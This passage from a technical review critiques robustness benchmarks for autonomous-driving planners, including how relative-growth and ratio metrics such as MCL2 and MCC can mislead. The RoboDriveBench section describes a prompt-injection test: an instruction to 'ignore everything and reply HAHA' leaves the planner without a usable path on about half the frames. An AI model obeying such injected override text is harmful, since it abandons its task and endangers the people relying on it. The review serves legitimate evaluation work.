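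| Disturbance | UniAD, L2 | UniAD, collisions | ST-P3, L2 | ST-P3, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 m | 0.00% | 1.58 m | 0.09% |
| Noise | 1.30 m | 0.31% | 4.07 m | 4.12% |
| Blur | 1.30 m | 0.77% | 3.28 m | 1.67% |
| Weather | 1.32 m | 0.79% | 2.26 m | 0.31% |
| Digital distortion | 1.27 m | 0.24% | 2.50 m | 0.98% |
| Mean of the four corruption groups | 1.30 m | 0.53% | 3.03 m | 1.77% |
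| Mean of the six attacks | 1.99 m | 0.84% | 2.79 m | 1.60% |

The relative growth in L2 error looks very different once the two kinds of disturbance are apart:

| Rows in the average | UniAD | ST-P3 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 58.4% | 81.9% |
| Corruptions only | 20.0% | 90.9% |
| Attacks only | 84.0% | 75.9% |

Under common corruptions, the gap between the planners is much wider than in the headline figures. Under attacks, the order reverses, and UniAD's error grows more relative to its clean error. Attacks add less error to UniAD (0.91 m) than to ST-P3 (1.20 m), but UniAD starts from a lower clean error, which causes the reversal derived in the previous section.

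The collision figures are in percentage points. UniAD's clean collision rate is zero in this test, so its relative growth is undefined and "0.74%" can only be a difference between two rates. The ten rows give a difference of 0.71 points. For ST-P3, the printed 1.66 matches the mean collision rate under disturbance, apparently without subtracting the clean rate of 0.09%, and the actual increase is about 1.58 points. With corruptions alone, the increases are 0.53 points for UniAD and 1.68 for ST-P3.

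Jiang and colleagues also conclude that noise and weather are the most harmful groups of corruption and that digital distortion is the least harmful. Their table supports this for UniAD's L2 error, where the four groups differ by at most 6 cm, but not for UniAD's collisions, since blur causes more than twice as many as noise. For ST-P3, weather is the least harmful group on both metrics. The paper also describes the 2.48 m that noise adds to ST-P3's error as large compared with the other three groups "combined (1.09 m)", but 1.09 m is the average of those three groups, and their total is 3.28 m.

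The clean scores are another reason for caution because they differ from the models' usual scores. UniAD's usual endpoint collision rate is 0.31%, or about 16 overlaps at each horizon over the 5,119 standard frames, so the paper's rate of 0.00% probably means that the test used fewer frames or a different collision check. ST-P3's clean L2 error of 1.58 m matches neither its usual averaged score (2.11 m) nor its endpoint score (3.28 m). These differences make it risky to compare the paper's numbers with those from other papers, though they don't invalidate comparisons within it.

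### Does multitask design make a planner robust?

UniAD performs five tasks (tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy prediction and planning), while ST-P3 has one task each for perception, prediction and planning. Jiang and colleagues attribute UniAD's smaller losses to this difference, arguing that the tasks supply complementary information, so one task can correct another's errors.

That could be true, but comparing only two planners can't establish it, because they differ in many other ways. Fang and colleagues count 131.8 million parameters in UniAD and 10.8 million in ST-P3. The networks also use different normalization layers, which rescale their internal features. ST-P3's layers do this with averages stored during training, which may fit noisy images badly. Any of these differences could produce the same gap.

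Some of the paper's own results also fit poorly with the explanation. In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues injected adversarial noise at a single stage of UniAD. The noise worsened almost every later task, and they concluded that the planning module has a limited ability to recover from upstream failures. If the tasks reliably corrected each other's errors, a fault in one should do less damage.

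UniAD's tracking accuracy, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, falls from 0.576 on clean images to an average of 0.147 under corruption and 0.150 under attack. Tracking fails about equally badly in both cases, but L2 error grows by 20% under corruption and 84% under attack. Under common corruptions, UniAD seems to plan tolerably well even when its tracker hardly works. This may be because the plan relies on the car's own motion, which UniAD also receives and which corrupted images don't affect. Such redundancy is useful, but it has little to do with the number of tasks.

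CoIRL-AD, one of the planners that Fang and colleagues tested, is a partial counterexample. The part that imitates human driving has no trained module for outputting detected objects, yet severe noise adds only 2 cm to the planner's L2 error, less than it adds for any of the other five planners. Isolating the effect of multitask design would require training the same network with and without the extra tasks and corrupting the inputs of both versions.

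### RobustE2E's simulator runs

Jiang and colleagues also tested ST-P3 in the CARLA simulator on a short and a long route, each driven at clear noon, in heavy rain at night and on a wet, cloudy evening. They computed an adversarial noise pattern in advance on nuScenes images and added it to the images from the four simulated cameras.

| Average of six runs | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
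| Driving Score | 88.2 | 29.5 |
| Route completed | 100% | 64.9% |
| Outside the lane | 11.8% | 27.3% |
| Collisions | 0 | 1 |

In one run, the car swayed, veered left and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on. In another, it got stuck at the opposite roadside until time ran out. A much weaker attack, in a further demonstration, pushed a small robot car off course on a test track of about 6 m². The paper concludes from these cases that complete driving systems amplify the weaknesses of their models.

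The runs show that a modest pattern in the images can cause a planner to fail when it otherwise finishes every route. They provide little evidence about common perturbations, since every disturbed run used an attack. They also don't measure amplification, because the nuScenes test and the simulator differ in images, noise pattern and score, and the robot car used a different and much simpler network. A test of amplification would apply the same disturbance to the same planner in both settings and put the losses on a common scale.

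### Six planners under severe noise

Fang and colleagues tested six planners on nuScenes with Gaussian noise at severity level 5, the strongest setting. These averages exclude attacks. The table shows the scores before any repair.

| Planner | L2, clean → noise | Increase | Growth | Collisions, clean → noise | Increase (points) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 → 5.29 m | 2.01 m | 61% | 1.61 → 5.13% | 3.52 | 219% |
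| UniAD | 0.94 → 1.38 m | 0.44 m | 47% | 0.29 → 0.95% | 0.66 | 228% |
| SparseDrive | 1.13 → 1.50 m | 0.37 m | 33% | 0.30 → 1.30% | 1.00 | 333% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 → 0.80 m | 0.22 m | 38% | 0.07 → 0.31% | 0.24 | 343% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 → 0.77 m | 0.20 m | 35% | 0.08 → 0.29% | 0.21 | 263% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 → 0.65 m | 0.02 m | 3% | 0.18 → 0.25% | 0.07 | 39% |

Absolute increase and relative growth in L2 error rank the planners in nearly the same order here, because the less accurate planners' error mostly grows more in both metres and per cent. SparseDrive changes places with two planners close to it, but the other five stay in the same order.

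ST-P3's collision rate, however, rises by 3.52 percentage points, the largest increase of any planner and about 15 times DistillDrive's. In relative terms, ST-P3 has the second-smallest growth, after CoIRL-AD, and DistillDrive has the largest. ST-P3's collision rate grows to 3.2 times its clean value, and DistillDrive's grows to 4.4 times. Under noise, one in 20 of ST-P3's plans overlaps another road user, against about one in 300 of DistillDrive's, so relative growth alone can mislead readers about which planner withstands noise better.

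### Two scoring conventions in one table

Fang and colleagues note that SparseDrive's scores in this table are endpoint scores. The same is probably true of other planners. ST-P3's clean 3.28 m equals its published endpoint score, and UniAD's 0.94 m closely matches the 0.947 m that *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* reports using UniAD's own endpoint metrics.

The scores of the other three planners look like averages rather than endpoint errors. The paper's study of the repair method's components gives a second set of SparseDrive results under the same noise, with L2 errors of 0.36, 0.73 and 1.25 m at 1, 2 and 3 seconds. These are far below SparseDrive's endpoint scores of 0.50, 1.36 and 2.62 m, and they nearly match DistillDrive's 0.36, 0.75 and 1.29 m. The paper's tables for fog, snow and brightness also appear to use this lower set, which would explain the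 mismatch in SparseDrive's fog score noted in the previous section.

Converting the collision rates to the averaged convention gives a rough check on whether the rank reversals hold. The convention's weights are known, and the paper lists rates at 1, 2 and 3 seconds. If the rates start at zero and change linearly between those points, ST-P3's clean rate becomes 0.77% on the averaged scale, close to its published 0.71%. For SparseDrive, the recovery rates in the component study imply a clean rate of about 0.08% and a noisy rate of about 0.41%.

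| Planner | Collision increase, averaged scale | Relative growth |
|---|---|---|
| CoIRL-AD | 0.07 points | 39% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.21 points | 263% |
| DistillDrive | 0.24 points | 343% |
| SparseDrive | about 0.3 points | about 400% |
| UniAD | about 0.6 points | about 350% |
| ST-P3 | about 1.7 points | about 220% |

The reversal between ST-P3 and DistillDrive remains clear after the conversion, but the one between UniAD and DistillDrive disappears because their relative growth is now about the same. The conversion also shrinks SparseDrive's absolute increase by two thirds while raising its relative growth, so relative growth doesn't cancel out a difference in scoring convention.

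### When L2 error and collision rate disagree

Fang and colleagues repeated the test with fog, snow and brightness changes at severity 5. Each cell below gives the L2 error, then the collision rate.

| Planner | Clean | Fog | Snow | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 m, 0.18% | 0.64 m, 0.36% | 0.64 m, 0.53% | 0.66 m, 0.26% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 m, 0.08% | 0.62 m, 0.12% | 1.03 m, 0.40% | 0.75 m, 0.20% |
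| DistillDrive | 0.58 m, 0.07% | 0.63 m, 0.12% | 0.97 m, 0.44% | 0.60 m, 0.12% |
| UniAD | 0.94 m, 0.29% | 1.03 m, 0.32% | 1.18 m, 0.97% | 0.98 m, 0.33% |
| ST-P3 | 3.28 m, 1.61% | 5.77 m, 5.38% | 7.69 m, 6.58% | 4.06 m, 2.42% |

Snow adds 0.01 m to CoIRL-AD's L2 error and almost triples its collision rate. CoIRL-AD has by far the lowest L2 error of the planners in snow, but its collision rate is higher than those of DiffusionDrive and DistillDrive, whose L2 errors grow by 0.46 and 0.39 m. Of the three disturbances, brightness changes cause CoIRL-AD's highest L2 error but its lowest collision rate.

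Early in the plan, snow also affects UniAD's L2 error and collision rate differently. One second ahead, its L2 error is 0.44 m on both clean and snowy images, but its collision rate rises from 0.13% on clean images to 0.38% in snow. One attack in *RobustE2E* had the opposite effect, nearly doubling UniAD's L2 error, to 2.05 m, without causing any recorded collisions.

Every frame counts toward the mean L2 error, but the collision rate depends on the few frames where another road user is close to the planned path. CoIRL-AD's collision rate is 0.35 percentage points higher in snow, or about 18 more overlaps per horizon in the standard 5,119 frames. If snow moved only those 18 plans, each 3 m further from the human driver's path, the mean L2 error would rise by about 1 cm. A robustness test that reports only L2 error can therefore miss a large rise in collisions.

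### Position errors and a change of city

Fang and colleagues also combined motion blur with random errors in the car's estimated position and heading. In the main test, the errors had a standard deviation of 1 m for position and 2° for heading. The researchers left the recorded human path, the object labels and the camera calibration unchanged.

| Planner | L2, clean → disturbed | Collisions, clean → disturbed |
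|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 3.28 → 3.94 m | 1.61 → 3.08% |
| UniAD | 0.94 → 1.68 m | 0.29 → 1.30% |
| DistillDrive | 0.58 → 1.14 m | 0.07 → 0.77% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 → 1.00 m | 0.08 → 0.26% |
| CoIRL-AD | 0.63 → 0.63 m | 0.18 → 0.19% |

UniAD and DistillDrive degrade more under the combined position error and blur than under the strongest image noise, on both metrics. This disturbance is only at the third of five levels, so tests that corrupt only pixels may leave out one of the more damaging everyday faults. Because the experiment applied the position error and blur together, it doesn't show how much of the harm each caused.

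DistillDrive and DiffusionDrive have almost identical clean scores and lose similar amounts of L2 accuracy, but DistillDrive's collision rate rises elevenfold and DiffusionDrive's about threefold. CoIRL-AD seems almost unaffected. However, the paper describes how the false position enters each of the other five planners and describes no such route for CoIRL-AD. If the false position never reached CoIRL-AD, its result is not evidence of robustness to position errors.

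For UniAD, the paper gives all five levels:

| Typical position and heading error | 0.2 m, 0.5° | 0.5 m, 1° | 1 m, 2° | 2 m, 5° | 4 m, 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 error | 1.62 m | 1.85 m | 1.68 m | 2.30 m | 4.05 m |
| Collision rate | 0.85% | 1.22% | 1.30% | 1.75% | 2.68% |

Most of the degradation seen at moderate corruption levels already appears at the mildest level, where UniAD's L2 error is 72% above its clean value. L2 error then dips between the second and third levels, while the collision rate keeps rising. A straight line through these points would poorly describe how UniAD responds to mild corruption, which is presumably the kind a working car meets most often.

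Moving a planner to a new city can increase its error more than severe image corruption does. Fang and colleagues trained SparseDrive only on the Boston recordings and tested it on uncorrupted images from three districts of Singapore. Its L2 error was 0.61 m in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 m in Singapore. In the main tests, where SparseDrive was trained on data from both cities, severe snow raised its error only to 0.85 m. The comparison is loose because the Singapore scenes contain different roads and traffic, and some may be harder.

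Collision rates in the Singapore test were 0.51% in Holland Village, 0.45% in One-North and 0.10% in Queenstown, against 0.01% in Boston. The relative increase from Boston to Holland Village is 5,000%, mostly because the Boston rate is so small. One-North and Queenstown have nearly the same L2 error (1.06 and 1.08 m), although their collision rates differ by more than a factor of four.

In a small selection of scenes with close interactions between vehicles, less than 5% of the Singapore test data, the Boston-trained planner appeared to collide less often on corrupted images. Its collision rate was 1.15% on clean images, 0.51% in fog and 0.19% with changed brightness. With so few scenes, these rates may reflect only a few overlaps counted as collisions, though fog could conceivably make a planner more cautious.

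### How much does the repair recover?

The noise, weather and position tests mainly evaluated P²-TTA, a repair method that adjusts a planner while it is running. At each new frame, the method compares the car's actual position with the position predicted by the previous frame's plan. It combines this error with a measure of the object detector's uncertainty, then changes about 0.1% of the network's parameters to reduce both. If the change doesn't reduce the position error, the method discards it. An update takes 20 milliseconds on average.

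On recorded drives, the car's observed position is where the human driver took it. At every frame, the method therefore receives part of the path it is scored against, half a second late. This isn't cheating, because the method never sees the future path that determines the score, but it is an advantage. The advantage disappears when the planner drives the car itself, because the observed position then reflects the planner's own decisions, including its mistakes. The closed-loop results of Fang and colleagues are therefore the better test of the method.

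The average recovery rates are hard to interpret. Under noise, as the previous section showed, CoIRL-AD's near-complete recovery of a 2 cm gap inflates the six-planner mean. The same problem affects most of the planners in fog, which adds 9 cm or less to the error of every planner except ST-P3, so removing a centimetre or two counts as a large recovery. The reported mean L2 recovery rates of 57.6% in fog and 26.0% in snow are therefore weak evidence that the method works better in fog.

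| L2 error removed by the repair | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 3 cm | 5 cm |
| DistillDrive | 2 cm | 10 cm |
| SparseDrive | 1 cm | 5 cm |
| DiffusionDrive | 4 cm | 9 cm |
| CoIRL-AD | 1 cm | 0 cm |
| Average of these five | 2 cm | 6 cm |

On average, the repair removes more than twice as much error from these five planners in snow as in fog. For ST-P3, however, it removes more in fog (1.99 m) than in snow (1.15 m).

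Recovery rates also include improvements unrelated to corruption. On clean images, the same procedure lowers ST-P3's L2 error from 3.28 to 3.14 m. Under noise, it lowers the error from 5.29 to 4.60 m, a reported recovery of 34.3%. If the planner is compared with its own clean score both before and after the repair, the gap shrinks from 2.01 to 1.46 m, a recovery of 27%. The full gain under noise is real whatever its source, but the lower figure better measures how much the repair reduces the effect of noise.

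Position errors corrupt the signal that the method depends on. The method recovers 57.5% to 72.1% of UniAD's added L2 error at the first three levels, 3.9% at the fourth and −0.3% at the fifth. Collision recovery at the fifth level is still 52.4%, so the two metrics give different results for how much the method helps, as they do for how much the corruption harms planning.

### Weather in nuScenes-C

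In *DIVER*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead tested their planner, also called DIVER, on an existing corrupted dataset, nuScenes-C. It applies 27 types of corruption at five severity levels to the nuScenes validation scenes, and they chose snow, rain and fog. DIVER generates several candidate paths and is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards varied and safe paths, so that they don't all copy the human driver's. The table compares it with three other planners that also generate several candidates. Each weather column gives the mean of the collision rates at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and the last two columns use the mean over all three weather types.

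| Planner | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Increase (points) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.36% | 0.24 | 304% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.13 | 158% |
| MomAD | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.19% | 0.09 | 96% |
| DIVER | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.16% | 0.15% | 0.08 | 119% |

SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive have the same collision rate on clean images, so DiffusionDrive comes out as more robust on every measure. Testing with corrupted images can evidently separate planners that perform alike on clean ones. The clean collision rates of all four planners are within 0.02 points of each other, but in bad weather the worst planner has twice the collision rate of the best.

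The ranking of DIVER and MomAD also depends on the metric. DIVER has the lower collision rate on clean images and in every kind of weather, and its absolute increase is slightly smaller, but its relative increase is larger. The absolute increases differ by less than 0.01 percentage points, or less than one overlap per horizon in 5,119 frames, so it is safer to conclude that bad weather adds about the same number of collisions to both.

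Song and colleagues don't report L2 error for these tests, objecting that it penalizes safe paths that differ from the human driver's. This objection favors their own planner, DIVER, which is designed to produce varied paths, but their Bench2Drive results give it some support. DIVER has a higher L2 error than SparseDrive on that benchmark (1.05 m against 0.87 m) but a better Driving Score (49.2 against 44.5). Still, without L2 error, readers can't tell whether the weather moved DIVER's plans less than the other planners' or just moved them in less dangerous directions.

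These results also conflict with those of Fang and colleagues on whether fog or snow causes more collisions. SparseDrive's collision rate is 0.36% in nuScenes-C fog and 0.12% in their fog, although its clean rate is about 0.08% in both papers. In snow, its rate is 0.30% in nuScenes-C and 0.49% in their test. The two papers used different software to simulate the weather, and the strength of the effects may also differ. A finding that a planner is robust to fog therefore applies only to the software and settings used in that test.

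Song, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GraphWorld*, present a newer planner from largely the same team and again chose snow, rain and fog from nuScenes-C for its robustness test. The two papers have several baseline planners in common, but their clean collision rates agree only partly:

| Planner | Clean rate in *DIVER* | Clean rate in *GraphWorld* |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.61% | 0.29% |
| VAD | 0.21% | 0.26% |
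| SparseDrive | 0.08% | 0.10% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| MomAD | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| DIVER | 0.07% | 0.07% |

In a longer test with six-second plans, SparseDrive and MomAD each have the same collision rates in both papers at 4, 5 and 6 seconds, so the team evidently carried over some results and changed others. The difference for UniAD is too large to be due to rounding and probably comes from a different collision check or model version.

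Even small differences between reported clean collision rates can substantially change the relative increase. SparseDrive's 0.36% collision rate in fog is 350% higher than the clean rate of 0.08% in *DIVER* and 260% higher than the 0.10% in *GraphWorld*. The absolute increases are 0.28 and 0.26 percentage points.

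## A benchmark that scores language-model planners by ratios

RoboDriveBench, a robustness test from December 2025, evaluates planners built on vision-language models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. Its main measure is each planner's score on corrupted inputs divided by its score on clean inputs. Some planners with good ratios have more error and more collisions than planners with bad ratios.

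### What the benchmark tests

The benchmark applies eleven corruptions to the nuScenes validation data. Six simulate darkness, brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion in the sensor data, each at three severity levels. All six alter the camera images, and all but darkness also alter the lidar data. "Motion" is a zoom blur in the images and a small error in the car's position and heading for the lidar. The other five change the prompt, the text that the language model receives along with the images.

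Three of the seven systems are versions of the developers' own planner, RoboDriveVLM: one with cameras only, one that adds lidar and radar, and one that also has a repair method called test-time adaptation (TTA). TTA adapts the planner to part of the test data before scoring, which gives this version an advantage over the other six. UniAD and VAD contain no language model, so they were run only on the sensor tests.

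The last two systems, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, are reproductions. The developers retrained both using RoboDriveVLM's language model, but had no training data for the steps in which these planners describe and analyse the scene. *OpenEMMA* (Xing, Qian and colleagues, 2024) used off-the-shelf language models without retraining and reported average L2 errors of 2.8 to 3.0 m. The OpenEMMA reproduction has a clean error of 0.95 m, so its results may be a poor guide to the original's.

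The stated test size is 250 scenes and 5,689 frames per corruption, but both numbers are probably wrong. The nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes. The stated total of 64,559 predictions is 11 × 5,869, so two digits in the frame count seem to be swapped. Removing one frame per scene from the 6,019 validation frames also leaves 5,869.

### MCL2 and MCC

The two headline measures are MCL2 (mean corruption L2) and MCC (mean corruption collision). With $L$ for average L2 error, $C$ for average collision rate, and subscripts $p$ and $c$ for perturbed and clean input,

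$$\mathrm{MCL2} = 100\cdot\frac{L_p}{L_c}\,(1+v) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MCC} = 100\cdot\frac{C_p}{C_c}\,(1+v)$$

Here $v$ is the share of invalid outputs, from which the software cannot extract a path. Nearly all the published values match these formulas if $v$ counts only the invalid outputs beyond those on clean input. For example, an attack on DriveVLM's prompt raises its L2 error from 0.69 to 0.92 m and its invalid outputs from 3 to 673. The error ratio is 1.33 and $v$ is (673 − 3)/5,869, or 0.114, so the MCL2 is 148%.

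If there are no invalid outputs, both measures equal the relative growth plus 100%, so an MCL2 of 130% means the planner's L2 error grew by 30%. Neither measure uses a reference model, unlike the corruption error for image classifiers.

### How the ratios change the ranking

The table gives averages over the six sensor corruptions.

| System | L2, clean → corrupted | MCL2 | Collisions, clean → corrupted | MCC |
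|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDriveVLM with TTA | 0.39 → 0.44 m | 113% | 0.14 → 0.15% | 104% |
| RoboDriveVLM | 0.39 → 0.44 m | 111% | 0.14 → 0.18% | 127% |
| RoboDriveVLM, camera only | 0.43 → 0.56 m | 131% | 0.18 → 0.25% | 137% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 → 0.81 m | 117% | 0.29 → 0.45% | 157% |
| VAD | 0.72 → 0.86 m | 119% | 0.22 → 0.52% | 236% |
| UniAD | 0.66 → 0.94 m | 142% | 0.13 → 0.65% | 499% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 → 1.09 m | 115% | 0.58 → 0.56% | 96% |

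OpenEMMA has the highest L2 error on corrupted data but the third-best MCL2. It has the best MCC of the seven systems, even though only UniAD collides more often under corruption. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM has about half OpenEMMA's error and less than half its collision rate, but scores worse on both ratios.

Darkness is a less clear-cut case. It raises the camera-only RoboDriveVLM's error from 0.43 to 0.65 m, an MCL2 of 153%, and VAD's from 0.72 to 0.77 m, an MCL2 of 107%. RoboDriveVLM is still more accurate in the dark, by 0.12 m, but darkness adds over four times as much error to it as to VAD, so VAD is more robust by absolute increase as well as by ratio. RoboDriveVLM's high ratio is a reason for concern here because its error rises steeply with the severity of the darkness, from 0.51 to 0.56 to 0.89 m across the three levels. VAD's scores for the separate levels are not published,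 and it could well be the better planner at the hardest one.

Averaging over severity levels also hides what the extra sensors contribute. With lidar and radar, RoboDriveVLM's error is 0.39 and 0.40 m at the first two levels of darkness, so these levels barely affect it. At the third level, the error is 0.91 m, slightly worse than with cameras alone, even though nothing disturbed the lidar.

In rain, the ratio and the absolute increase in error also rank the two planners in opposite order. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM's error rises by 0.09 m and OpenEMMA's by 0.14 m, but their MCL2 scores are 121% and 115%, respectively.

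The developers explain that OpenEMMA's MCC stays below 100% because its clean collision rate is already high, which limits further increases. This implies that a planner can get a good MCC by driving badly on clean data. The explanation is also incomplete, because a rate of 0.58% can still rise, and a ratio below 100% requires fewer collisions than on clean data. OpenEMMA's rate fell slightly under most corruptions, for example from 0.58% to 0.53% with changed brightness. That drop is about three overlaps per horizon, too few to suggest that the change in brightness made the planner safer.

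### UniAD's 908%

The largest ratio in the benchmark is UniAD's MCC of 908% under motion, where its collision rate rises by 1.05 percentage points, from 0.13% to 1.18%. The same percentage-point increase would have given OpenEMMA an MCC of about 280%.

UniAD's clean collision rate in RoboDriveBench is close to its usual 0.12%, but Li and colleagues measured 0.62% for the official UniAD model with a stricter collision check. That model has the same clean L2 error, 0.66 m, as the one in RoboDriveBench. Fog adds 0.43 points to the collision rate in RoboDriveBench, which gives an MCC of 431%. If fog added the same amount under the stricter check, the MCC would be 169%.

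The 908% may also result from a copying error. UniAD's L2 error under motion is 1.18 m and its collision rate is 1.18%, so someone may have copied the first number into the second table. The ratio is correct for 1.18 and 0.13, so any copying happened before the division. The paper's supplement gives separate results for each severity level, but only for the five language-model systems, so it can't be used to check UniAD's figure. The match could be a coincidence, since motion also raises UniAD's L2 error the most. Still, UniAD's next-highest collision rate is 0.69%, in snow, with an MCC of 531%. Leaving motion out for every system lowers UniAD's average collision rate to 0.54% and puts OpenEMMA last, at 0.56%.

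A large ratio is easier to interpret next to the rates behind it. *FocalAD* (2025) reports that its planner's collision rate rose from 0.09% on nuScenes to 0.97% on a set of scenes with aggressive traffic, an "increase factor" of 10.8. Among the planners compared in the paper, it ranked first on both the increase factor and the collision rate in aggressive traffic.

### Other slips between text and tables

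Several statements in the benchmark's text don't match its tables:

- The text attributes UniAD's 908% to "extreme weather", but the figure belongs to motion.
- It describes DriveVLM's L2 error as rising from 0.29 to 1.83 m when characters in the prompt are garbled. The clean L2 error is 0.69 m, and 0.29 is the clean collision rate in per cent.
- It gives RoboDriveVLM an MCC of 598% when words are missing from the prompt. That is the camera-only version. The full version has 437%.
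- It finds no significant rise in MCC from commands added to the prompt, but RoboDriveVLM's is 160% in that test.
- It says that MCL2 and MCC stay below 100% in most scenarios with TTA. Only 6 of the 22 values do, and just one of those is an MCL2.
- It blames step-by-step reasoning for weak MCL2 and MCC scores in DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, although OpenEMMA has the best MCC under sensor corruption.

Rounding also affects the ratios. The developers seem to have calculated TTA's MCC from rates rounded to two decimals, so 0.13% against 0.14% gives 93%. For snow, the more detailed results in the supplement give about 96%.

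### Frames without a path

Invalid outputs are rare under sensor corruption, but some prompt changes cause thousands of them. The table shows the full RoboDriveVLM without TTA. Its clean scores are 0.39 m and 0.14%, with no invalid outputs.

| Corruption | Change to the prompt | L2 | Collisions | Invalid | MCL2 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit errors | Garbled characters | 0.42 m | 0.16% | 0 | 106% | 114% |
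| Transmission corruption | Missing words | 1.35 m | 0.63% | 0 | 344% | 437% |
| Command overwrite | An added command such as "Speed up" | 0.43 m | 0.23% | 0 | 109% | 160% |
| Conversational interference | Passengers' remarks | 0.44 m | 0.15% | 0 | 111% | 105% |
| Malicious attack | An instruction to ignore everything and reply "HAHA" | 0.40 m | 0.10% | 2,916 | 151% | 101% |

The first four could happen in ordinary use, while the last is a deliberate attack.

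Under the attack, RoboDriveVLM produces no usable path on 2,916 of 5,869 frames, or 49.7%. L2 error and collisions can't be measured on those frames, so both averages exclude them. The remaining frames have almost the same L2 error as before and fewer collisions, so the averages alone make the planner look safer under attack.

The factor $1+v$ is meant to correct this, but it is only 1.497 here. The MCL2 of 151% is slightly better than the 153% of the camera-only version in darkness, which produced a path on every frame. The MCC comes out at 101% because the lower collision rate cancels the penalty:

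$$\mathrm{MCC} = 100 \cdot \frac{0.097}{0.143} \cdot 1.497 \approx 101\%$$

By this measure, a planner that fails on half of all frames is almost as safe as it was before the attack. The penalty for failures can at most double a score. If the planner failed on every frame, the score would be undefined because there would be no average to multiply.

The MCC formula also understates TTA's main benefit, which is fewer invalid outputs under attack. TTA cuts them from 2,916 to 32, a 99% reduction, but the MCC falls only from 101% to 84%.

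### Other ways to count failures

Alternatively, the benchmark could score what the car would do when a plan is missing. *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a system that checks each learned plan and replaces it with a fallback trajectory if, for instance, the plan leaves the road or touches another road user's predicted path. A missing plan could trigger the same replacement, so every frame would have a trajectory to score.

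For a rough idea of the effect, take the simplest fallback, which is to continue straight ahead at the current speed. Li and colleagues found that this gives an L2 error of 0.83 m and a collision rate of 1.08% on nuScenes. If RoboDriveVLM used it on the 49.7% of frames without a path, and those frames were typical, its scores under attack would be

$$0.503 \times 0.40 + 0.497 \times 0.83 \approx 0.61\ \text{m}$$

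$$0.503 \times 0.10 + 0.497 \times 1.08 \approx 0.59\%$$

The L2 error would be about 156% of the clean score, close to the published MCL2. But the collision rate would be about 400% of the clean rate, while the published MCC is 101%. Part of that gap comes from the stricter collision check that Li and colleagues use, so 400% is probably too high.

The choice of fallback can greatly affect trajectory error. A car that brakes from 36 km/h at 5 m/s² stops after 10 m. If the human driver kept going at the same speed, the plan is 20 m off after three seconds, even if stopping was the safest option. Collision rate is therefore the better metric for a braking fallback, although it is also flawed because the recorded car behind can't react.

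A simpler alternative is to report the failure rate separately, as Xing and colleagues did in the original OpenEMMA tests. They counted a path as a failure if its error exceeded 10 m within the first second. With one language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, OpenEMMA's reasoning steps reduced the failure rate from 24.0% to 16.1% but raised the L2 error from 2.46 to 2.81 m. Xing and colleagues attribute the higher error to OpenEMMA's poor plans for hard scenes on which the simpler method had failed. This is consistent with the results if the newly included scenes had an average error of about 6.2 m and the error on the other scenes stayed the same. Comparing the two methods only on frames where both succeeded would test the explanation directly.

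In *LightEMMA*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) report format errors in a separate column, then try to repair them. Their software looks for the twelve numbers that make up a plan, even if brackets are missing or the model has added text. This reduced GPT-4o's format-error rate from 7.78% to 0.08%. They then reran the remaining cases until all 3,908 frames had a valid plan. The method makes L2 errors comparable because they cover the same frames for every model. It is less realistic as a test of driving, since even the fastest model needed 4.5 seconds per frame and a moving car can't wait for a second attempt. Rerunning would also help little against the "HAHA" attack if the model gave the same reply every time.

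A benchmark should at least publish the failure rate separately, because that rate needs no assumptions about what the car does next. RoboDriveBench publishes the counts, so readers can recover the information its ratios obscure.

### Are language-model planners more robust to bad sensor data?

The developers conclude that language-model planners are more robust to sensor corruption, since their ratios mostly stay between 100% and 200% while UniAD's MCC reaches 908%. The absolute scores only partly support this. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM has a lower L2 error and collision rate than UniAD and VAD under all six corruptions. But VAD beats DriveVLM on both metrics in darkness, changed brightness and fog, while DriveVLM is better on both in snow, rain and motion. OpenEMMA has the highest average L2 error of the seven and a higher average collision rate than VAD.

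Where the language-model planners do better, the reason may be the motion data they receive rather than the language model. DriveVLM receives the car's path over the last two seconds, and OpenEMMA receives five seconds of speed and curvature. Corrupting the images does not change these inputs. The benchmark's UniAD and VAD models have the same clean L2 errors as the official versions that Li and colleagues tested, whose planning modules do not receive ego status directly. Li and colleagues also tested a version of VAD whose planning module does receive it, and its plans hardly changed when the camera images were blank. Adding that version to RoboDriveBench would help separate the effect of the language model from the effect of the extra motion data.

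OpenEMMA's results look like those of a planner that makes little use of its camera. Its L2 error is between 1.07 and 1.11 m under every sensor corruption at every severity level, and the mildest fog raises it as much as the heaviest. Such a planner should do about as well on clean images, so the jump from the clean score of 0.95 m is odd and may come from some other difference between the clean run and the rest. Qiao and colleagues observed a similar dependence on past motion in other language models, which often continued to predict a right turn just after the car had completed one. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* tested 12 vision-language models on questions about driving scenes and found that, when images were degraded or missing, the models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or the text of the prompt. RoboDriveBench scores only the path, whereas Priyadershi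 and Frtunikj also examined Alpamayo R1's written explanations.

Planners that rely on their cameras can look very poor on the same ratios. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports that blank images raise its planner's L2 error from 0.59 to 2.76 m and its collision rate from 0.09% to 1.83%. By RoboDriveBench's definitions, these results give an MCL2 of 468% and an MCC of about 2,000%.

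## What an unchanged average error can hide

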